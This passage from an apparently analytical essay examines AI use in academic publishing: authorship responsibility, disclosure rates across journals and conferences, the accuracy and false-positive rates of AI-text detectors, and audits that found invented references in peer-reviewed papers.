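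3. A language model can't hold warrant, because it can't understand, justify or defend a claim.
4. Some uses of a model don't ordinarily affect her judgment, such as formatting. This is routine delegation. In cognitive delegation, she relies on the model's output to choose a hypothesis, a method, a source or an interpretation.
5. Cognitive delegation is acceptable if she evaluates the output in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code or weighing other interpretations. She doesn't have to be able to produce the result from scratch.
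6. A disclosure records where and how she says she used the model. It doesn't establish that she evaluated the output properly or could defend the claims that came out of it.

A better test, he concludes, is to have the author reconstruct her reasoning and defend it.

The fourth step explains why even a detailed form might not help. Suppose the doctor with the blood-pressure trial asks a chatbot for a list of earlier trials. The delegation is routine if she reads each one and also runs a proper literature search, but cognitive if she uses the list to decide which trials count as evidence. The tool and prompt are the same either way, and "AI used to find references" would be a true disclosure in both cases.

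Scientists constantly rely on work they couldn't defend, such as a colleague's statistics, and this could be an objection to the first step. Mirończuk answers it in the second step, since the statistician can defend that part. The argument then depends heavily on the third step. If the doctor's chatbot picked the statistical test and she can't say why it is appropriate, no one on the paper can defend that choice.

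A bigger limitation is that warrant doesn't make a claim true. The doctor might explain every line of her analysis and still have drawn an unlucky sample. A researcher who can't explain his result might also happen to be right. Mirończuk presents warrant as necessary for responsibility and doesn't claim that it guarantees accuracy.

It is also unclear how a journal would test for it. Mirończuk suggests questioning authors live, without a model to help them, about their evidence, assumptions and choice of methods. He says a single exchange wouldn't be conclusive and nobody has yet validated the approach. It suits a thesis defence much better than ordinary peer review, where authors answer in writing and could have a chatbot draft the answers. If a journal wants a declaration about responsibility, he suggests it could ask authors to confirm that they followed good practice, but he admits that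 someone who would lie about using AI could lie about this too. He still wants authors to report AI use that affects their methods.

His own AI statement illustrates the difficulty. He used models to help edit and translate, but also to elicit counterarguments and find implicit assumptions, and he says he evaluated everything they produced. Counterarguments can easily shape an argument, so some of this may have been cognitive delegation. As his sixth step would predict, the statement alone can't show whether it was.

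### Reviewers can't check everything

The most common reply is that reviewers don't have time, since a careful review still takes a person hours while a plausible paper now takes little effort to write. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain about authors who submit many papers with small variations on one theme, a problem that AI tools make worse. The NeurIPS chairs argue that an author who submits AI-generated text shifts the work of verifying it to the reviewers.

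A reader of Staiman's first essay commented that judging papers on their merits is a nice idea but hardly a plan for handling a tenfold increase in submissions. The same thread included a concern that editors will rely more on personal and institutional reputation, which would be worse for newcomers than any AI rule.

When reviewers can't examine everything closely, knowing how a paper was produced could help them decide where to look. ICLR took this approach for its 2026 conference, using detection tools to flag papers that might contain a lot of AI-generated text. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, then looked for concrete problems such as false claims or invented references. Because the tools can be wrong, ICLR acted only when the chairs found such problems. NeurIPS went further and treated a very high detection score as enough to reject a paper.

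ICLR's approach makes sense only if AI-written papers are worse on average. *An analysis of AI generated content*, posted on the forum LessWrong, applied the NeurIPS method to submissions at a research workshop and found that the best papers were "still mostly human-written". This is some evidence that AI-written papers are worse, but reviewers may simply dislike chatbot prose, and the finding doesn't show whether the flagged papers contained more errors.

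Some clues don't depend on knowing how a paper was produced. Another of Staiman's readers proposed that authors submit their references in a standard format, so that a program could look up every one. Staiman doubted that this would catch much, because he thinks the real problems lie in the data and results. He also conceded that even good reviewers will miss some harmful uses of AI. The concession is serious because he wants journals to govern by outcomes, and they can't penalise errors that nobody finds.

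Conferences can combine these views. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section on AI use, and its sample text also has them say how they checked the output, for example that two authors tested the AI-written code. Authors remain responsible for everything, and a substantial falsehood from a model counts as their own ethics violation. This combination is sensible because a statement that two authors tested the code gives a reviewer something specific to ask about, though the reviewer still has only the authors' word for it.

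### How labs differ from authors

All three views carry over to labs, but none of them carries over intact.

| | Authors | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are | Millions of papers a year | A few companies with the most capable models |
| What readers have in front of them | The argument, and sometimes the data and code | A summary of tests they mostly can't see |
| Whether outsiders can repeat the work | Often, at some cost | Often not, without the tested checkpoint and confidential details |
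| Who can respond to a false report | Editors, arXiv, employers | Customers, insurers and governments, but no editor who can retract a system card |

A guarantor is useful if someone eventually discovers the mistake. Another trial can contradict the doctor's result, and her editor can then hold her responsible. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-2, the error might come to light only when someone uses the model to help develop a weapon, and by then sanctions would do little good. The worry about unfair suspicion is also weaker for labs. A detector singles out individual authors, perhaps because of how they write English, whereas auditing every leading lab doesn't imply that any of them did something wrong. Labs do, however, have a better claim to secrecy than most authors.

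Checking is more practical for AI labs than for researchers, because auditors could cover all the leading labs, while journals can't investigate every author. But each check of a lab has to go much deeper. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that today's best practice reaches only the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now, even a good audit would rely partly on the company's word. The NeurIPS chairs' idea about the burden of proof applies well to labs, since a lab can keep logs of its tests far more easily than a researcher can document every sentence she writes.

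The advice to judge the work itself is the hardest to apply. A reviewer can read most of a philosophy paper's argument on the page, but a system card only describes work done inside the company. To judge that work, an outsider needs the model, the settings and the logs. This is roughly the access auditors are asking for, so judging a lab's work is largely the same task as checking its report.

But Mirończuk's question still applies. The people who signed off on "below CB-2" should be able to explain why the scores support that verdict and answer someone who doubts it. The outside reviewers wanted something very close to this when they asked Anthropic for its non-public data and for answers to follow-up questions.

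### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much unfairness to honest authors a journal should accept to catch dishonest ones. But much of it depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- How many authors hide AI use that they were supposed to report, and are they avoiding a penalty or misunderstanding the rule? Clearer rules would fix confusion but would do little about fear.
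- Do reviewers really mark down papers whose authors disclose AI use? Hosseini and colleagues' case for hiding disclosures until publication depends on it.
- Can a check catch undisclosed use without accusing many honest people, especially those who write in a second language? Schuklenk thinks not, and the NeurIPS chairs rejected papers on the assumption that it can.
- Do papers with a lot of AI-generated text contain more errors than other papers? If they don't, provenance is a poor guide to where reviewers should look.
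- How many serious errors do reviewers miss when they judge only the manuscript? The more they miss, the less a journal can rely on judging the work.
- How often would an outside check change a lab's conclusion about its own model, and would the lab have found the mistake anyway?

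## Whether authors disclose AI use when told to

To work out how many authors hide AI use, we need to know how many used AI in a way their journal wanted disclosed, and how many of those disclosed it. Disclosures are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to count the authors who should have disclosed, and the best-known figure on the subject depends on a rough estimate of that number.

### Disclosures in published papers

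Two researchers at Peking University, He and Bu (2025), produced that figure in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that 3,556, about 70%, required authors to disclose AI use. Another 1,529 had no policy that they could find, 27 banned AI writing, and only two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

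They then analysed 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. AI use grew at about the same rate whether or not a journal had a policy. On a logarithmic scale, average monthly growth was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in journals without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

We can learn little about disclosure from this, though. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing, so by this measure a journal's policy would seem to have failed even if all its authors used chatbots and disclosed it. He and Bu also don't know when each journal adopted its policy, and they accept that some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in the publication process.

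To study disclosure, they searched the full text of 164,579 papers. They used a program to find words such as "ChatGPT" near words such as "used" or "assisted", then a language model to judge whether the authors were disclosing help with their writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) contained such a disclosure. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

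He and Bu suggest that policies may be nudging some researchers to disclose their AI use, but Mirończuk points out that their analysis doesn't show this. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and two thirds of the disclosures came from those journals, which is roughly the share we'd expect if policies made no difference.

### What the 40-to-1 ratio means

He and Bu also report that for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use in early 2025, only one disclosed it. Their method doesn't identify individual papers as suspect, although Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of using AI admits it.

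It works on groups of abstracts, and starts from how often particular adjectives occur in text that people wrote and in text that a chatbot wrote. If a share α of the group's text came from a chatbot, then for each adjective:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × chatbot frequency

Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of chatbot abstracts. If it appears in 3% of the abstracts a group of journals published in March, then α is 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. An estimate from one word would be unreliable, so the method uses all the adjectives together and picks the α that makes the observed counts most likely.

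He and Bu checked the trend with three other methods. The results of two, also based on word frequencies, matched it closely. Those of the third, an online detector run on only 30 abstracts a month, matched it less well. He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic technical prose or non-native speakers' English could still push the estimate up.

A ratio of 40 to 1 and a disclosure rate of 0.43% imply that α was about 17% in early 2025. That could mean that a chatbot wrote 17% of the abstracts entirely, or that it wrote half the text in 34% of them. In the second case, twice as many authors would have used AI, and the ratio would understate how many did not disclose it.

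As a measure of how many authors broke a rule, however, 40 to 1 is almost certainly too high:

- The method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, as He and Bu say themselves. Many journals exempt at least some polishing from disclosure, so an author could raise the estimate without owing anyone a statement.
- The ratio includes papers from journals that had no AI policy.
- The 76 disclosures were in the methods or acknowledgements. Some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, which readers of the published paper never see. He and Bu's program also looked for separate AI statements, but only under headings where "AI" or "LLM" comes before "declaration", "statement" or "disclosure". It would probably miss a heading such as "Declaration of generative AI use", unless the text happened to fall within another section that it recognised.
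- About two thirds of the full texts came from journals that make more than three quarters of their articles free to read. Such journals published only 27% of the papers in the collection that He and Bu drew on.

The 0.43% rate for early 2025 is also based on very few disclosures, at most 19, because the full-text sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025.

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures of AI use in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. The researchers searched for disclosures anywhere before the references and read every article the search flagged. Most of the disclosures were in articles published by Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. The sample included Elsevier's subscription articles, whereas He and Bu's download links led mostly to open-access papers. If we put 3.7% into He and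 Bu's calculation, the ratio falls from 40 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. This mixes different fields and periods, so it isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the original ratio depends on the choice of sample.

Smaller counts in medicine also found disclosure rates of a few per cent. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports disclosures in 51 of 2,046 research articles (2.5%). *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in one ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026.

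In *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, Sweeney and colleagues studied ten orthopaedic journals that all required disclosure, which avoids one of the problems with He and Bu's ratio. They report AI-generated content in 89.8% of 196 articles, but disclosure of AI use in only 1.0%, which would be two articles. The 89.8% figure is hard to believe, and they warn that detectors can wrongly flag heavily edited prose. They also note that some authors may not know what they have to report.

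### What authors tell journals when they submit

Publishers, unlike readers, can see rejected papers and the answers authors gave on submission forms. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used this access to compare what authors disclosed about their use of AI with what a detector found.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 through 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they could treat flags on earlier abstracts as mistakes. The detector flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before October 2022, a false-positive rate of 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23%.

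At the old error rate, only about 26 of the 2024 flags would be mistakes. The rate may have risen since, perhaps because people now write a little more like chatbots, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher to explain all the flags. However, the detector can't distinguish text composed by a chatbot from text translated or edited by one. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI, so translation and language editing probably account for much of the AI use.

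The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit. Its comparison of detector flags with disclosures covers 7,177 manuscripts from a later period, January to June 2025. The detector flagged 36% of the abstracts, but authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all submissions. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use. This is probably the same result, since 9% is a quarter of 36%. The quoted passage doesn't date the figure and puts it right after the 23% for 2024, so a reader could easily take it for a 2024 figure.

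Even if every manuscript with a disclosure was also flagged, three quarters of the flagged manuscripts had none, so at least 27% of all submissions had a flagged abstract and no disclosure. This is much better evidence than the 40-to-1 ratio, because the flags and the disclosures come from the same manuscripts and all the authors had been told to disclose. It still doesn't show how many authors meant to deceive. Some may have had a chatbot tidy their English and thought the question didn't cover that.

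Two other medical publishers have counted disclosures without running a detector. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025 in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. The journals asked every author about AI use, and 2.7% declared some. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%, and a later reply to a reader, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, mentions rates of up to 6%. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, about 12% for data analysis and statistics, and 8% for drafting. Authors declared AI use more often for letters and opinion pieces than for research papers, and the JAMA Network has since stopped accepting letters and opinion pieces drafted with AI.

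BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues looked at the 25,114 research papers that the group's 49 journals received from then until November. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them, and the rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October. Of those who disclosed, 87% had used AI to improve their writing. Only 15 said they had used it to write code. Medical papers often need code for their statistics, and chatbots were quite good at writing it by 2024, so 15 in 25,000 looks far too low.

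Both teams suspect that authors underreport AI use. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their work, but comparing these figures with disclosure rates overstates the gap, because the surveys cover any use of AI and each disclosure covers only one paper. A researcher who used a chatbot on one of her last five papers would count as a user in the survey but would need to disclose it for only that paper.

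### Two conferences where disclosure is common

Disclosure rates are much higher in computer science. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi used a language model to search for disclosures of AI use in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They found disclosures in 12,577 of the ICLR papers (64%) and 1,290 of the EMNLP papers (40%). In all 100 papers they checked, the model's results matched human judgments of whether the paper contained a disclosure.

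Neither number is a compliance rate, because Mohapatra and Pruthi didn't estimate how many authors used AI. The ICLR count also includes statements that the authors did *not* use AI, though probably few, since 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mention editing the paper.

Many of the disclosures give readers very little information. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that a language model helped with readability and grammar but not with ideas or experiments, and that the authors take full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the submissions had no authors in common. The detector Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated, so perhaps many authors asked a chatbot to write their disclosure and got the same one.

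A copied statement can still be true. All 95 groups may have used AI only for polishing, and many honest authors would happily use a standard form. But a group that had used AI to design its experiments could have pasted in the same paragraph. The identical statements make up less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures, though the count would miss slightly reworded copies.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists about what authors should disclose. Respondents rated 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose).

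| Task | Need for disclosure | Share of ICLR disclosures that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% |

Authors mostly disclose using AI for editing, which respondents thought rarely needs disclosing. Far more papers need editing than need synthetic data, so this pattern doesn't show that authors hide other uses. It does suggest that readers can learn little about the uses that matter even when the disclosure rate is high. Respondents wanted disclosure more when human involvement was low and less when it was high, by about half a point in each direction.

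The disclosures also often didn't match what respondents wanted. While 71% of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility for the result, only 23% of disclosures at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP included such a statement. Almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks the authors had not used AI for, the detail respondents wanted least.

The survey was small, and its respondents volunteered. Their average age was under 27, and half of them had less than a year's experience reviewing papers. Senior reviewers, who have more influence over what gets published, may want different things.

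### Why the rates are so far apart

| Papers | Period | How authors disclose | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers in all fields, mostly open access | 2023 to 2025 | Depends on the journal | 0.1% |
| Published engineering articles | 2025 | Mostly in Elsevier's declaration | 3.7% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | Answer a question at submission | 2.7% |
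| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | Compulsory statement at submission | 5.7% |
| Submissions to AACR journals | January to June 2025 | Compulsory statement at submission | 9% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | Checklist or main text | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

Disclosure rates vary partly because researchers looked in different places. An author may tick "yes" on a submission form without the published paper mentioning AI use, so rates based on published papers will tend to be lower than rates based on submissions. Giving authors an obvious place for the statement, as Elsevier does, also helps. But the JAMA Network asks every author directly and still gets rates in the low single digits, so a well-designed form isn't enough.

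The field probably matters more. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey in which researchers in quantitative and experimental fields were more open both to using AI and to disclosing it. A computer scientist also risks much less by admitting to using a language model at a conference full of people who build them than a surgeon does by admitting it to a medical editor. ICLR threatened to reject papers that didn't disclose AI use, which may also have increased disclosure. The conference papers are also more recent than most of the medical ones, and both use and disclosure were rising quickly in that period.

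A high disclosure rate doesn't necessarily mean good compliance. If 90% of ICLR authors used AI to edit their papers, a disclosure rate of 64% would mean that more than a quarter of those who used it didn't disclose it. Of the studies in the table, only He and Bu's and the AACR's compare disclosures with an estimate of use, and only the AACR's does so for the same manuscripts under a single publisher's rule.

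### Many authors think their use is too minor

*Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* is one of the few studies that asked researchers why they hadn't disclosed. The survey included 110 researchers who had used generative AI, of whom 75 had never disclosed it. They could pick several reasons:

- 60% said the use was too minor to be worth disclosing.
- 56% didn't think disclosure was necessary.
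- 19% didn't know how or where to disclose.
- 17% said that nobody had required it.
- 16% worried about how others would see it.

Fear ranks surprisingly low on this list. Staiman, in The Scholarly Kitchen, ranks it first, though he may hear more from anxious people because his company sells help with manuscripts. But survey respondents may prefer to say "it was minor" rather than "I was afraid", and fear can also lead to the first answer, since someone who is afraid to disclose has a good reason to decide that her use was minor.

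Authors also set their own thresholds for disclosure. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use if he could have done the task himself and the tool only made it faster. By that standard, a good writer could let a chatbot draft her whole paper without disclosing it. Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, which similarly found that authors stay silent partly because they have decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, and partly because using AI has come to seem normal.

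Staiman adds that some authors don't notice they are using AI, now that companies such as Microsoft build it into ordinary search and word processing. Others find disclosure a burden, because each publisher has different requirements and a full account can take hours to write.

Clearer rules should help with much of this. But authors who worry about their reputations may also fear disclosing in the wrong way. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of what editors of health-education journals expect, calls the situation "confusing and potentially perilous" for researchers.

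### Whether readers trust an author less

Authors have less reason to fear disclosing AI use if readers don't mind it. The evidence on whether readers mind is mixed, partly because the experiments compare different things.

He and Bu cite two studies that support the fear. Schilke and Reimann (2025) conclude that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report evidence of a "social evaluation penalty" for using AI. In an experiment by Niszczota and Conway, laypeople also had less trust in researchers who delegated work to a language model. But none of these studies tested reviewers who were deciding whether to accept a paper.

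An experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) is closer to academic publishing, and its results are less discouraging. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, participants rated research abstracts that came with statements of how much a person and a language model had contributed. Abstracts written by a person and edited by a model scored highest for clarity, while those written entirely by a model scored lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract came with no statement, readers speculated about who had written it instead of judging its quality. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy.

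These results don't necessarily contradict the others. It's not surprising that readers react differently to "AI edited my English" and "AI wrote this." Their reaction also depends on what they assume when an author says nothing. If they assume she wrote every word herself, a disclosure can only reduce their trust in her. If they already half suspect she used a chatbot, an honest statement that she used it only for editing may reassure them. That suspicion should become more common as more people use AI, and disclosure would then reduce trust less. This is speculative, though, and an author who needs to publish this year can't count on it.

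*AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that journals tell reviewers how they may use AI, but don't seem to tell them how to weigh an author's disclosure. A reviewer could therefore mark down a paper for a use the journal allows without breaking any rule. The AACR found that manuscripts with flagged text were more likely to be rejected before review, wherever the authors worked. This doesn't show that disclosure is penalized, because most of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure, and they may have been weaker papers.

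Mohapatra and Pruthi, much like Hosseini and colleagues, suggest hiding disclosures about language help from reviewers until the review is over. They also see an advantage for authors who disclose, because they can point to the disclosure if a detector later flags the paper.

### Few authors expect anyone to check

Staiman also blames weak enforcement, but it is hard to tell how much stronger enforcement would help. ICLR threatened authors with rejection and has the highest disclosure rate of any venue in the table, but it also differs from the medical journals in almost every other way. The AACR's experience with its own reviewers is a little more informative, because the rule changed while the people and the journals stayed much the same. In late 2023 it banned reviewers from using generative AI, but simply announcing the ban had only a temporary effect. The number of reviews that the detector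 flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban came in, then started climbing again. Evanko and Di Natale put the drop at more than 50%, but by those counts it was about a quarter.

At least one journal, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, doesn't require authors to disclose AI use because its editors have no consistent way to screen for it, according to the policy quoted by He and Bu.

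## Whether undisclosed AI use can be detected without accusing the innocent

An editor who wants to screen for hidden AI use can run a manuscript through a detector, look up its references, search it for leftover chatbot remarks, or ask the author for earlier drafts. A conference can plant hidden marks in documents to catch reviewers who secretly use AI. These methods differ in how many innocent people they implicate and in how much a correct result proves.

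### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The simplest detectors measure how predictable each word of a text is to such a model, and classify very predictable text as machine-made. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) explains that others compare the probabilities different models assign to the same text. Classifiers instead learn patterns that distinguish human from AI text by training on large collections of both.

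Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers, splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. The NeurIPS chairs point out that a score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, not that a chatbot wrote every word.

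All detectors work only from the finished wording, so they can't determine who had the ideas, who ran the analysis, or what the journal allowed.

### Flags on text that people wrote

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time were more likely to flag English as AI-generated when non-native speakers had written it. Test results from 2026 are more varied, but people still cite the 2023 finding as though it applied to all detectors.

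Park and colleagues, one of whom works for the editing company Wordvice, tested 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers. Each manuscript came with a second version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Those from 2018 to 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text, so they count any flag on them as false. Five of the detectors show how widely the results varied:

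| Detector | False positives on the original | False positives after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An editor who picked the wrong tool from this list would accuse nearly everyone. A native speaker's corrections made some detectors more likely to flag the text and others less likely, so the results don't show a general bias against non-native prose. A false-positive rate of 0% isn't enough to recommend a detector, because a detector that never flagged anything would also have that rate.

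The leading commercial detectors, which Park and colleagues didn't test, do much better on text from before chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the latest version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period, and it flagged two, or 0.01%. That matches the company's own figure of roughly 1 in 10,000. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) reports the company's figure and an outside audit that found a rate near zero on longer passages. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. A sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1%, but the AACR's larger test on old abstracts found a rate of 0.22%.

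Requarth originally argued in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that detection was useful only for studying large groups of texts. After talking to independent computer scientists, he corrected himself and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by a major model. He still distrusts the companies' own error rates as a guide to real-world use.

False positives are much harder to measure on recent papers, because nobody knows for certain which ones were written without AI. Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, of which Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of the theology ones. Karr and colleagues found that both detectors tend to give higher scores to text with long words and academic vocabulary, and they worry that the detectors may treat fields unevenly. But neither detector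 flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts. Unless theologians have changed how they write, most of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use.

### Flags on text that AI edited

A detector can correctly detect AI use and still get an author into trouble for something the journal allows. To study this, Karr and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Flash produce several new versions of each abstract, including one that improved the prose of the author's own abstract and one written from the body of the article. Pangram flagged about 97% of the abstracts written from the article, but also 64% of the improved versions of older abstracts and 80% of the improved versions of recent ones. GPTZero flagged about 85% of the abstracts written from the article and between 38% and 49% of the improved ones.

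Karr and colleagues describe the improved versions as lightly edited and a stand-in for permitted AI use. That is a little generous, since they told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and change at least something. An author who asked only for grammar corrections might get far fewer flags.

The NeurIPS chairs got a more reassuring result when they tried Pangram on ten 100-word passages from papers published in 2022. They had GPT-5.5 alter the passages, and Pangram flagged none of the edits they considered permissible, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. With only ten passages, though, Pangram would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them even if it flagged a quarter of all permissibly edited passages.

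As another precaution, the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, so that one AI-written paragraph would be less likely to affect the score of the text around it. This reduced the share of submissions that scored 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. It also weakened the check; when the chairs tried the same setting on ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely, three scored below 90%.

They were less careful about guilt by association. Of the 178 papers they rejected without a normal right of appeal, 77 had scored at least 90%. Another 79 were included because they had scored at least 80% and had an author with several solo submissions or another rejected paper. A researcher whose paper scored 85% could therefore lose her normal right of appeal because of what a co-author had submitted without her.

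Journals can also raise the false-positive rate without noticing if they count ambiguous results as AI. GPTZero and Pangram label some texts "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both tools' "AI" labels, but much higher rates when "mixed" counted as AI. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold if the test also accepted low-confidence labels.

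### Authors who disguise AI text

Detectors do worst against people who try to fool them. Karr and colleagues put their AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, one of several commercial "humanizers" that reword text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the abstracts still meant the same thing. The rewording also made them about a quarter longer, which a journal with a word limit might notice, though a determined cheat would presumably shorten them.

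A writer may be able to evade detectors without a humanizer by having a model imitate a particular author's style. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on such imitations. According to The Decoder, the detectors caught nearly all the text that came from simple prompts but missed far more of the imitations, and they had the most difficulty with scientific writing. Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that even Pangram caught only 71% of the AI-written texts in a non-English test.

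An author who discloses that a chatbot polished her English may be more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the paper and then disguises the result. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score shouldn't count as evidence of misconduct unless something else supports it.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations if few authors used AI. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 manuscripts with a detector that flags 90% of those whose authors used AI (its sensitivity). The share of flags that are correct is:

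correct flags ÷ all flags = (AI use × sensitivity) ÷ (AI use × sensitivity + no AI use × false-positive rate)

| Authors who used AI | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.22% | 1,800 | 18 | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 90 | 22 | 81% |

In the third row, more than two thirds of the accused are innocent, although the detector is as good as in the first. A figure of 1% is plausible if the editor is looking for papers that a chatbot wrote outright. According to the NeurIPS chairs, Pangram classed only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Even in the first row, where 92% of flags are correct, 160 of the people flagged are innocent.

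A flag counts as "correct" in this table if the author used AI, whether or not the journal allowed it. In a hypothetical case, 500 of the 10,000 authors had a chatbot draft their paper against the rules, 3,000 had one polish their prose as the journal allows, and 6,500 used none. If the detector flags 90% of the drafted papers, 64% of the polished ones and 0.22% of the rest, the editor gets about 2,384 flags. More than 99% of them are correct, but only 450, or 19%, are for papers that broke a rule. The 64% comes from Karr and colleagues' rewrites, so it may be too high for lighter editing. Even with a lower rate, unless it is close to zero, many flags could still fall on authors who followed the rules, because those who only polish their prose can easily outnumber rule-breakers.

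Better detectors won't fix this. A journal could avoid the problem by banning all AI editing, but that would take legitimate help away from people who write in a second language.

### References that don't exist

Looking up references works differently, because a reference to a nonexistent paper is a fault whether a person or an AI invented it. A program extracts each reference and searches bibliographic databases and the web for it. If the program can't find it, a person checks whether the paper exists.

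Relying on the program alone would mean accusing many innocent authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30, spread across 14 papers, as invented. One of the 30 had a real title and venue, but none of the listed authors had written the paper. ICLR reports that its own program flagged references to foreign-language papers because the submission's authors had translated the titles into English.

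After human checking, several audits have found invented references in papers that passed peer review:

- GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 invented references in 53 of them, about 1%, each of which had gone past three to five reviewers. One paper alone contained 15, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, which adds that GPTZero was promoting a product that checks citations.
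- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of these were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.
- The organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found over 100 that cited nonexistent work. They rejected all of them, even though some authors had probably booked their travel. Those authors now have to resubmit in the normal way.

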